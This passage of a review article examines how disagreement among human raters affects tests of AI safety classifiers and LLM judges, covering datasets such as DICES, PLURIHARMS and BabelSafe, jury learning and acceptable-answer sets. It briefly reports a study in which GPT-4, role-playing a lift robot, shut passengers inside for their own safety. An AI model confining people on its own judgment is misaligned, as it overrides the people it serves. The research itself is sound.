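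The researchers found an even stronger pattern in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score responses to real users' requests. They trained a model to predict which prompts would divide people and read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. For 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as unfair to developers who choose a cautious policy, such as refusing whenever anyone would consider an answer unsafe. A model that consistently follows such a policy will lose points on these prompts. The judge's preference for answers may match that of most people, but even then its verdicts would not show that people were divided. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs with diverging preferences, about as often as in the pairs on which people agreed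 (73%).

The proposed remedy is to remove divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. This makes sense for comparing how well models write or reason, since a disputed refusal has little to do with either. But it would work poorly for a test of refusals, because it would leave only the easy cases.

### Safety ratings in DICES

The 350 conversations described earlier, including the "scrawny" one, are one part of DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues report in *DICES Dataset* that all 123 crowd raters judged every one of these conversations. The researchers later found 19 raters unreliable, for example for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The published results use the other 104 raters, but the released data include all 123. The other part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters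 in India and the United States. Most rating tasks use only three to five raters per conversation.

About 60% of the ratings of the 350 conversations were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". These totals do not show how often raters split over a particular conversation, but they do allow a rough estimate. The crowd's majority called about 24% of the conversations unsafe. If the raters had been unanimous every time, 24% of the ratings would have been "unsafe" too. To reach 33%, at least 12% of raters on average must have voted "unsafe" on the conversations that the majority called safe:

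(0.33 − 0.24) / 0.76 ≈ 0.12

The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that everyone voted "unsafe" on the other conversations.

Some of these minority votes may come from the way the researchers combined the answers. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". If a rater accidentally answered "yes" to each question just 1% of the time, 15% of that rater's verdicts on perfectly safe conversations would be "unsafe":

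1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

The combined rating also covers more than harm. One question was about taking sides on controversial political topics, and others were about breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. A rater who thought the chatbot had endorsed a product would count as having called the conversation unsafe, even if they found it harmless. The overall rating therefore mixes judgments about harm with judgments about policy, but researchers can separate them because DICES includes the answers to the individual questions. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of opinion from rater error and poor task design.

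### Where people disagree on the scale of harm

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked only about harm and sought borderline cases. The researchers took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless (level 0) to clearly harmful (level 1). For a prompt about illegal firearms, level 0 was a question about the legal steps for buying a gun. Level 0.5 was a question about how "no questions asked" private sales work and whether they are really untraceable, and level 1 was a request for a guide to smuggling.

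The researchers used a search algorithm to select 150 prompts on a wide range of topics from the resulting 62,612. They aimed for about four fifths of them to fall between levels 0.4 and 0.8. This selection makes disagreement easier to study, but it means the results cannot show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

One hundred raters in the United States then each scored all 150 prompts, which gave 15,000 ratings. They rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to give a helpful and accurate answer. Their instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100. Raters followed their own values for scores in between. The researchers had already excluded eight people who failed attention checks.

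The raters' scores broadly followed the intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. They disagreed most about prompts between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts was the question from the start of this section about self-harm in the academic literature. Raters agreed much more on six extra prompts that the researchers had added as a check. The clearly harmful ones averaged a score of 92 and the clearly harmless ones averaged 7.

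Part of this pattern follows from the scale. If the average score is near 0 or 100, most ratings must be close to it, whereas an average of 50 can come from widely spread ratings. But the 100 raters disagreed more than the scale required, since they could all have given a borderline prompt a score near 50.

The finding matters for guard models because their decision thresholds often have to fall in this range. A developer who tests a guard model mainly on extreme examples will see high agreement between raters and learn little about the prompts that are hardest to decide.

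### How little rater traits explain

Li and colleagues recorded the raters' age, education and political views, among other details, and used questionnaires to measure traits such as values, moral attitudes and empathy. They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each kind of information could explain. Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm involved, explained 27%, while the raters' traits explained only 2.3%.

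The researchers still see a systematic pattern in the raters' traits. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings. The researchers also argue that traits are bound to explain a low percentage of the variation, because most of it comes from differences between prompts, which no fact about a rater can explain. This is a fair point, but if differences between prompts accounted for 60% of the variation, the traits would still explain only about 6% of the rest.

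Combinations of traits raised the share to 6.9%. The statistical model behind this figure used 24 predictors, chosen from about 90, to describe only 100 people, so some of the predictors may fit these raters by chance. In any case, two people with similar backgrounds and questionnaire answers could rate the same prompt very differently.

### Guard models compared with individual raters

Li and colleagues also tested how closely AI systems could predict the ratings. They set aside 50 prompts for the test and used the other 100 to adapt some of the systems. For each rater, they calculated the average distance between the system's predictions and that person's own ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged the results over all raters. They scored every system against these individual ratings and used average ratings only to adapt some of the systems.

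| System | Ratings used to adapt it | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes/no labels | none | 0.403 |
| Random guessing | none | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, probabilities | none | 0.364 |
| SafetyAnalyst | averages over all raters | 0.361 |
| SafetyAnalyst | the rater's own | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | averages over all raters | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | the rater's own | 0.196 |

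SafetyAnalyst is a safety model that weighs the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt. The GPT-4.1 figures in the last two rows come from showing that model example prompts with their ratings.

No system that gives one score per prompt could reach an error of zero here. If half of the raters score a prompt at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, any prediction between those scores, including a perfect prediction of the average rating, has an average error of 0.3. The errors in the table would be much lower if the target were the average rating, so they are not comparable with errors from studies that use that target.

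WildGuard's yes/no labels did slightly worse than random guessing. The format is partly to blame. A yes/no label can only stand for 0 or 1, so it is always off by 0.5 when a rater chooses the middle of the scale. Random guesses do better there. If they fall evenly across the scale, their expected error for a rating r is:

expected error = 1/4 + (r − 1/2)²

For a rating of 0.5, this is only 0.25.

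But the yes/no format can't account for all of WildGuard's error. If the random guesses did fall evenly across the scale, their overall error of 0.386 means that (r − 1/2)² averaged 0.136, where r is a rating from 0 to 1, so many ratings must have been near one end or the other. For ratings spread this widely, yes/no labels that always fell on the rater's side of the midpoint would have an average error between 0.13 and 0.23, while WildGuard's was 0.40. Even a perfect classifier could not reach that lower range with one label per prompt, because some raters would be on each side of the midpoint. The gap therefore reflects both WildGuard's mistakes and the raters' disagreement, and the average error does not separate them.

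Using WildGuard's probabilities instead of its labels reduced the error to 0.364. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is better treated as a matter of degree. But the result is still poor, since a program that rated every prompt 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.37 under the same assumption about random guessing. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because WildGuard's probability expresses how likely a prompt is to be harmful. A rater might reasonably give a low score to a prompt that is almost certain to cause a small harm.

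The results for GPT-4.1 show that the disagreement was not all random. Giving it average ratings barely helped, but giving it 100 of a person's own ratings reduced the error from 0.263 to 0.196. This could only work if people rated new prompts consistently with their earlier ratings. However, the model may have learned only how each person uses the rating scale, rather than what they consider harmful, since some people may use higher numbers than others for the same degree of concern.

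## Whose judgments should set the standard

People judge the same text so differently that a classifier's score depends on whom the tester asks. Many researchers recommend a broad panel. They argue that a classifier's decisions bind certain people, that a test should reflect those people's judgments, and that a well-chosen panel represents them. Kraus and Kroll (2025) defend a limited version of this argument in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They argue that developers should train and test a model on data that represents end users' preferences when those users need to agree with its decisions.

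A classifier's decisions affect its users and other people too. If a guard model lets through a false accusation, the person accused may be harmed without ever having used the chatbot. Being affected is a reason to be heard, but it does not settle how much a person's view should count. Few people, for example, would require a user's agreement before refusing to give them bomb-making instructions. Because women and Black people are common targets of online harassment, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that they might have a central place on a panel judging toxic comments, which would make it different from a panel of typical users.

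### Reporting a view or applying a rule

The main objection to testing against people's judgments is that a safety classifier enforces a written policy, so the policy determines the right label, whatever people feel about the content. Similarly, engineers test a speed camera against the legal limit rather than drivers' opinions of what counts as fast.

There are good reasons to base the labels on a published policy. It lets users predict what a system will block and gives them something specific to challenge. If the labels followed a panel's feelings, the standard would change with each new panel and nobody would be accountable for it. Most people also can't tell whether a list of chemicals is dangerous, and a majority may dismiss abuse aimed at a small group. A developer may also have legal duties that a panel can't override. And some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the developer's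 policy as an input, so labels based on a panel's personal opinions wouldn't test whether the model follows that policy.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of rating that people in this dispute often confuse. Descriptive rating collects people's own beliefs, as a survey does. Prescriptive rating asks people to apply one belief that the test makers have written down as rules. In descriptive rating, a split vote may reflect a real difference of opinion, which the test makers want to record, or a rater's mistake. In prescriptive rating, it is a problem to fix, because either a rater misapplied the rules or the rules are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind better in general, but warn that a dataset whose makers never chose between them is of little use for either purpose.

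They illustrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 raters into three groups of 20. All the raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
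| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition made none. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their personal feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Test makers who give raters a one-line policy may therefore be collecting opinions when they think they are measuring compliance with a rule.

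But raters can agree closely while following rules that capture the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose designers concentrated on getting raters to agree. Its labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll conclude that, for subjective tasks, test makers should rely on people's everyday understanding of a concept instead of trying to define it exhaustively. This advice suits a test of whether users find a classifier's decisions sensible, but it suits a test of policy enforcement less well because it is likely to produce the low agreement seen in the first two rows of the table.

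### Why rules need interpretation

Defenders of broad panels can reply that someone has to interpret a policy before applying it, and that careful readers can differ, as with the word "derogatory" earlier. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told of a deadly virus and a lockdown, the model shut two passengers in the lift for their own safety, which is only one possible reading of the law.

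The human check of *BabelSafe* gives some idea of how much room for interpretation a stated rule leaves. *BabelSafe* extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, including the EU AI Act, and used language models to write responses close to the boundary of each rule. Five language models then judged every response against its rule, and *BabelSafe* kept only those on which at least four agreed. The human check covered 20 responses in each of 13 language settings, or 260 in total. The ten raters on each panel saw each response with its rule and decided whether the response broke the rule.

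Individual raters matched the dataset's label in 72.6% of these judgments, compared with 82.7% for the majority. They matched it more often (88.1%) on simpler questions that the dataset's makers had generated directly from the rules. Near the boundary, raters often disagreed with the dataset even though they had the rule in front of them and the makers had already removed responses on which the language models disagreed.

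If the mismatches were only random slips, with every judgment having the same 72.6% chance of matching the label independently of the others, at least six of the ten raters would match the label on about 89% of the responses. The actual figure was about six points lower, a bigger gap than chance would easily produce in 260 responses. The mismatches must therefore have been concentrated on certain responses, where many raters were guessing or read the rule differently from the language models.

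This does not show that the raters were right. They were not required to have any expertise, and their instructions contained only two worked examples, so trained reviewers might have agreed more. The language models could also answer "ambiguous", while people had to choose yes or no.

The reply therefore supports having several people apply a policy, since their disagreements show where it is unclear, but it does not support replacing the policy with their personal feelings. If a classifier faithfully applies a policy that most users dislike, the fault lies in the policy, and retraining the classifier on users' opinions would make it enforce something other than the published rules. Descriptive ratings are still useful for judging whether the policy is acceptable. They can also help set the correct label when a policy refers to people's reactions, for example by banning content that a reasonable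 person would find degrading.

### Experts and crowds

Experts seem the obvious people to ask when the aim is to apply a policy. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) compares labels from experts and crowd workers, and argues that each group captures something the other does not and that testers should decide when to rely on which. It uses the same 350 conversations as Wang and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

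Whether a classifier passes a test can depend on whether experts or the crowd set the standard. By Wang and colleagues' figures, a guard model that copied the experts perfectly would be only 66% accurate against the crowd's majority and would appear to raise false alarms on 39% of the conversations that the crowd called safe. One that copied the crowd's majority perfectly would miss 60% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe.

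Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two groups' labels for each reason a conversation might be unsafe. It was 0.70 for political content and 0.66 for harmful content, but only 0.39 for breaches of company policy. The lower figure is understandable, because the experts were industry professionals who define guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, and they would know company policy better than the crowd.

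The correlation ranged by topic from about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations to 0.25 for personal insults, and it was also low for sexism and religion. Many topics had few conversations, so these figures are rough. Wang and colleagues suggest using expert labels for current company policy and crowd labels for general or culturally specific ideas of safety. One of their reasons is that a company can change its policy at any time, while social attitudes usually shift over years.

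The division makes sense, but the data only partly support the claim that crowds notice harms that experts overlook. The crowd's majority was stricter than the experts on only about 14 conversations. A minority of the crowd may still have noticed harms that the majority and the experts missed.

An expert who helped write a policy may apply an intention that never made it into the text. Because five experts verified a label that a colleague had already given, the published label does not show how often they would have disagreed if each had worked alone.

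### Two guard models tested against users

Kraus and Kroll, of the technology company Cisco, asked people who resembled a product's users for their judgments. A large American company had to choose between two guard models for a feature that answers questions from employees or customers. The guard model was meant to block questions that could lead to inappropriate, biased or unprofessional answers.

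The researchers ran both models on 7,795 questions from a public dataset with many controversial topics. Model 1 flagged 87 questions and Model 2 flagged 1,052. Model 2 alone flagged 988, and Model 1 alone flagged 23. The models gave the same label to 87% of the questions, but only because both left most of them unflagged, and Cohen's kappa was 0.09.

The researchers drew 50 questions from the disagreements, all flagged only by Model 2. This was an efficient way to compare the models, because questions on which they agreed could not favour either. They then recruited raters similar to the feature's users: fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80, with an undergraduate degree, in six English-speaking countries. They excluded six people who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 each judged ten questions, so each question received about 16 ratings.

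Raters judged whether answering a question required a personal opinion or a value judgment, choosing yes (1), maybe (2) or no (3). They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21. The average scores clustered mainly around 1.4, with a smaller cluster around 2.6. Kraus and Kroll concluded that users would prefer the stricter Model 2, because most of the questions it flagged did call for opinions or values.

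That conclusion goes further than the ratings, because nobody asked the raters whether the feature should block the questions. A user can agree that a question about the death penalty involves values and still want an answer. The raters applied the researchers' definitions, which is prescriptive rating, but the company chose to block such questions. The study is good evidence that many of Model 2's extra flags met the definitions, but weak evidence that users wanted them. The smaller cluster also suggests that Model 2 blocked some questions that raters did not think met the definitions.

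### Can a panel represent a group?

Kraus and Kroll warn that their method depends on knowing who the users are, and that people recruited through online platforms do not represent whole countries. But even a panel with the right mix of people represents a group's views only to the extent that people in that group agree with each other.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, developed a way to test this, in an early version of a framework now known as GRASP. They divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else:

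group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and other raters

An index above 1 means a group's members agree more with one another than with outsiders. At 1 the grouping makes no difference, and below 1 members agree more with outsiders. Agreement within a group is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders is measured with a similar statistic that compares only raters from different groups.

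A small group could have a high or low index by chance. To check for this, the researchers randomly reassigned the raters' demographic profiles many times, leaving the ratings unchanged, and recalculated the measures each time. A result counts as significant if few of the shuffled groups have a value at least as extreme.

The researchers applied the method to 104 crowd raters in DICES, the dataset containing the 350 conversations. Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant index. Combining race and gender did, as these examples show:

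| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to this preference. The preference explains the group's high raw agreement better than its high index, because Krippendorff's alpha already accounts for how often each label occurs.

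Half of the 20 groups had an index below 1. A White woman on this panel would be more likely to agree with someone outside her demographic group than with someone in it, so she could not speak for White women in general. Even among White men, agreement was low in absolute terms. This fits with *PLURIHARMS*, which found that raters' traits explained little of the variation in their harm ratings.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend prioritizing race and gender over age when recruiting raters, because the highest index for any combination of race and gender (1.26) exceeded the highest for any age group (1.05). But there were ten combinations and only three age groups, and the highest value among many small groups tends to be larger by chance, so the case for neglecting age is weaker than it looks. A varied panel is still a sensible precaution against a one-sided sample, provided nobody assumes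 one or two members speak for everyone like them.

### Jury learning

Every panel gives some people more influence than others, even if no one intended it. Gordon and colleagues made this choice explicit with a method called jury learning, which they tested on toxic comments. A model trains on a dataset that records who gave each label, and learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men.

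For each comment, the system draws a jury of raters who fit the specification, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. It can also show the jurors' predicted scores.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives the same prediction for every rater. A version of jury learning given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while jury learning's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

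Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The people who had labelled the original dataset, in effect an unplanned jury, were 74% White. The share of non-White people in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as large, or roughly three quarters. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed 14% of the classifications.

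Most of the moderators aimed for diversity and equal representation in their juries, and many gave extra seats to groups that the comments targeted. The juries did not mirror the general population, and the moderators did not intend them to. Someone who thinks a panel should mirror the platform's users could object, but they can at least see the composition. The moderators were themselves a narrow group, since all were under 35 and 12 of the 18 were White.

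The system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the average score is above 1, and the predicted scores are 0.8 for members of group A and 1.4 for members of group B. A jury with eight members from A and four from B averages exactly 1, so the comment does not count as toxic. Giving one of A's seats to B raises the average to 1.05 and makes the comment toxic. A verdict that depends on a single seat deserves less confidence than one that nearly any jury would reach.

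Predicted votes are a doubtful basis for a test, because the tester would be comparing one model's output with another's guesses about people. But a tester can apply the same idea to real votes by weighting them. In the invented test set from the first section, six of ten raters called response 2 unsafe. Suppose that five raters came from group A, four of whom voted "unsafe", and five from group B, two of whom did. If group B makes up 80% of the system's users, the weighted vote share is:

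0.2 × 4/5 + 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.48

The majority label changes from unsafe to safe, although no rater changed their vote. Both classifiers labeled the response unsafe, so both would now be counted as wrong. The weighted figure is also less reliable than it looks, because each group has only five raters.

### What a test set should state

Because such choices can change the labels, a test set's makers should state which population its raters represent. The description "crowd workers in the United States" leaves unclear whether the raters represent the public, the product's users or the people most exposed to harm. Readers also need to know how the makers recruited and excluded raters, and whether they weighted the votes.

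The makers should also publish the exact policy that raters saw and say whether raters applied it or gave their own views. They can collect both kinds of label for the same items, preferably from separate groups so that raters don't confuse the two tasks. A classifier's score against the policy-based labels then measures how well it enforces the policy. Differences between the two kinds of label show where people object to the policy or understand it differently.

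Someone must have the authority to resolve conflicts between principles. He and colleagues describe an exercise in which about 1,000 adults in the United States proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. If a response satisfies one principle and breaks the other, the votes on each principle do not determine how to label it.

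To handle such problems in legal systems, agencies issue more precise rules, courts follow earlier decisions, and some laws take precedence over others. He and colleagues tried two similar measures on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations: rewriting unclear rules and telling the AI interpreters how to read them. Both made the interpreters' judgments more consistent. But interpreters can still agree on a wrong reading, so the makers of a test set still need to name who chooses the reading and record the decisions.

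For the business feature that Kraus and Kroll studied, it would be enough to note briefly that the raters resembled the feature's users and applied the researchers' definitions of subjective and value-based questions, and that the company decided to block such questions. Users who wanted those questions answered would then know that they disagreed with the company's policy, not with the raters' labels.

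## Vote shares and sets of acceptable answers

Suppose ten raters judge an AI response, and five vote "unsafe" and five vote "safe". The panel may be divided, with each rater accepting only the label they chose. Or it may be flexible, with all ten raters finding both labels reasonable and picking one at random because the form allows only one answer. Half of the divided panel will consider a classifier's label wrong whichever one it gives, while everyone on the flexible panel will accept either.

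Both kinds of split probably occur in the studies described earlier. When a model declined to give specific advice about bed bugs but offered general information, a rater could reasonably have called the response either a refusal or an answer. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers each applied a firm standard, and neither would probably have accepted the other's score.

A rater's acceptable set contains every label the rater considers reasonable. With two labels, there are three possible sets: only "unsafe", only "safe", or both. A label's acceptance share is the fraction of raters who include it in their acceptable set, whether or not they voted for it. The acceptance shares for "unsafe" and "safe" can add up to more than 1 because a rater who accepts both labels counts towards both shares.

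### The forced-choice matrix

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when testers compare LLM judges with people who had to pick one label. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives the mathematics in full. It describes the step from acceptable sets to votes with a forced-choice matrix, which lists the probability that a rater with a given set picks a given label. If people who accept both labels choose at random, the matrix is:

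| Label picked | Accepts only "unsafe" | Accepts only "safe" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

To find the expected vote share for "unsafe", multiply each number in the top row by the fraction of raters with that acceptable set, and add the results:

divided panel: 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

flexible panel: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

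For acceptance shares, the last column changes to a 1 in both rows, because a rater who accepts both labels counts fully towards each. The next table adds a mixed panel, in which half the raters accept both labels.

| Panel | Only "unsafe" | Only "safe" | Both | Vote shares (unsafe, safe) | Acceptance shares (unsafe, safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
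| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Flexible | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

### Why more votes do not help

Guerdan and colleagues prove that a tester can recover the acceptable sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when several labels seem reasonable and gives them a separate answer for each possible set. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes.

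The tester generally can't work out from vote shares how many raters accept both labels, because the matrix column for those raters is exactly halfway between the other two. Two raters who accept both labels add the same expected votes as one who accepts only "unsafe" and one who accepts only "safe". The same problem arises if raters who accept both labels lean towards one of them, since their column is still a weighted average of the other two. A larger panel measures the vote share more precisely, but many combinations of acceptable sets would still produce it.

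The simplest solution is to add a third answer, such as "either", and tell raters to choose it whenever both labels seem reasonable. Each acceptable set then has its own answer, so the sets can be read directly from the votes. This can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without such an option.

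Under a rule such as "if in doubt, choose unsafe", everyone who accepts "unsafe" votes for it, so its vote share equals its acceptance share. But the tester still can't tell how many of those voters would also have accepted "safe".

Even without any rule, a label's acceptance share is at least as high as its vote share if raters make no mistakes, because everyone who votes for a label accepts it. In the invented test set from the first section, three of ten raters called response 3 unsafe, so between 30% and 100% of the raters would accept "unsafe", and between 70% and 100% would accept "safe".

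### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

Losing the sets of acceptable answers matters more when people and LLM judges choose among them in different ways, as they do in the invented example below. A tester can estimate an LLM judge's vote shares by asking it about the same response many times.

| | Only "unsafe" | Only "safe" | Both | Vote share for "unsafe" | Acceptance share for "unsafe" |
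|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Judge X | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge Y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Judge X has the same acceptable sets as the human raters. But when both labels are acceptable, the human raters pick "unsafe" a third of the time and X always picks it, so X's votes look too strict. Judge Y never accepts both labels, yet its votes match the human votes exactly, so a tester who compares votes will choose Y. If the developer then blocks every response for which at least half of the raters would accept the label "unsafe", the developer would block this response based on the human raters' or X's acceptable sets, but not based on Y's.

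Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect with nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one chosen by comparing sets of acceptable answers.

The tasks covered the toxicity of online comments, whether one sentence follows from another (three tasks), the quality of news summaries (four), factual accuracy (one) and chatbot replies (two). The researchers gave each judge two versions of the instructions, one asking for a single label and the other for all labels that could reasonably apply. With each version, they asked for ten answers per item.

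They measured performance on two practical tasks. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block, and its score is the share of items on which its decision matches the human panel's. An item counts as positive, for example toxic, if the acceptance share for that label reaches a chosen threshold. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is, such as the percentage of a chatbot's answers that are toxic. The error is the difference between the judge's percentage and the panel's. A judge can estimate prevalence well but filter badly, because wrongly flagged items can offset wrongly passed ones.

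The judges varied widely in how they handled doubt. For the fluency of news summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how likely a judge that picked the negative label was to also accept the positive one. The probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across three of the judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure of agreement with human votes. Relying on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimated share by 28 percentage points. Guerdan and colleagues give another example on their code page, in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced-choice agreement.

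Forced choice did not always mislead. On one of the sentence tasks, the same judge came first by forced-choice agreement and by prevalence error. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, every agreement measure worked about equally well when judges and people leaned the same way in cases of doubt, but measures based on majority labels failed when judges and people leaned in opposite directions. The rankings of these models matter little now because much stronger ones have replaced them, but a stronger model can still resolve doubts differently from people.

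### Human acceptable sets in the experiments

The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody asked the human raters for their acceptable sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled the sets under a range of assumptions. They supposed that a fixed fraction of the people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. If v is the vote share for the positive label and β is this fraction, then:

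acceptance share = v + β × (1 − v)

For response 3 in the invented test set, "unsafe" is the positive label and v is 0.3. The acceptance share is 0.37 if β is 0.10 and 0.67 if β is 0.53. If the developer wants to flag anything that at least half of the raters would accept as unsafe, the response should be flagged if at least two of the seven people who voted "safe" would also have accepted "unsafe". Classifier B, which called it unsafe, would then be right and classifier A would be wrong, although the votes have not changed.

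The researchers had no human figures for β, so they varied it over the range they had estimated for the LLM judges. How much a tester loses by relying on forced choices depends on where people fall in this range. Up to a β of about 0.2 to 0.3, judges chosen with the best measures that compare whole vote shares were almost as good as those chosen with acceptable sets. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can seriously mislead testers, but not how often it does so in practice.

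The model is also one-sided, because it allows people who picked "not toxic" to accept "toxic" as well, but never the reverse. Only one of the 11 tasks, the one on toxic comments, concerned safety, and none involved judging whether a chatbot had refused. For the toxicity task, the researchers deliberately sampled comments on which raters disagreed, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary traffic.

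### Correcting old votes with 100 new ratings

Many existing test sets contain only forced choices, and collecting them again would be expensive. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting about 100 new pairs of ratings. For each pair, a person first picks one label and then marks every label that seems reasonable. (An appendix describes 200 pairs, one for each item.) The tester uses the pairs to estimate β, then applies the formula to all the old votes. In the experiments, judges chosen this way performed almost as well as those chosen with complete knowledge of the acceptable sets.

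This test was easy for the correction, however, because the researchers built the simulated human sets on the correction's own assumption that β is the same for every item in a task. Real people are probably more flexible about borderline items than about clear ones. Response 4 in the invented test set received no "unsafe" votes, but with a β of 0.3 the formula gives it an acceptance share of 0.3. That would mean three in ten people would accept "unsafe" as a label for an answer about the weather. Every response would score at least 0.3, so a developer who used 0.3 as the threshold for flagging would flag the entire test set.

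An estimate from 100 pairs is also quite uncertain. If 70 of the 100 people pick "safe" and 21 of those would also accept "unsafe", the estimate of β is 0.3, with a 95% range of about 0.19 to 0.41. The acceptance share for response 3 is then between 0.43 and 0.59. The correction should be more reliable for ranking judges over a whole test set than for deciding the label of a single contested item. Estimating β separately for clear and contested items would help, but it would need more pairs.

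### Asking people for acceptable sets

Researchers have collected something close to sets of acceptable answers from people, though not for safety. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to label images of digits. For each image, raters marked every digit from 0 to 9 as "yes", "no" or "unsure". An average of six people judged each image.

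On average, 14% of people expressed uncertainty about at least one digit for ordinary handwritten digits, compared with 42% for computer-generated images, many of which were ambiguous. Flexibility seems to depend heavily on the material, which is another reason to doubt that a single β fits both clear and contested items.

Pavlovic and colleagues chose separate questions because survey research has found that people told to "select all that apply" tend to tick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. A safety test that used this format could therefore make raters seem to accept fewer labels than they do. It would be better to ask separately whether "unsafe" is a reasonable label for the response and whether "safe" is.

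The wording can also lead raters to select options they don't personally accept. Some of the instructions that Guerdan and colleagues gave to LLM judges asked for all options that fit "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria". A person who firmly considers a response unsafe might still tick "safe" under such an instruction, knowing that other people read the policy differently. The acceptable set would then describe the rater's beliefs about other people, and disagreement between raters would look like individual raters accepting more than one answer.

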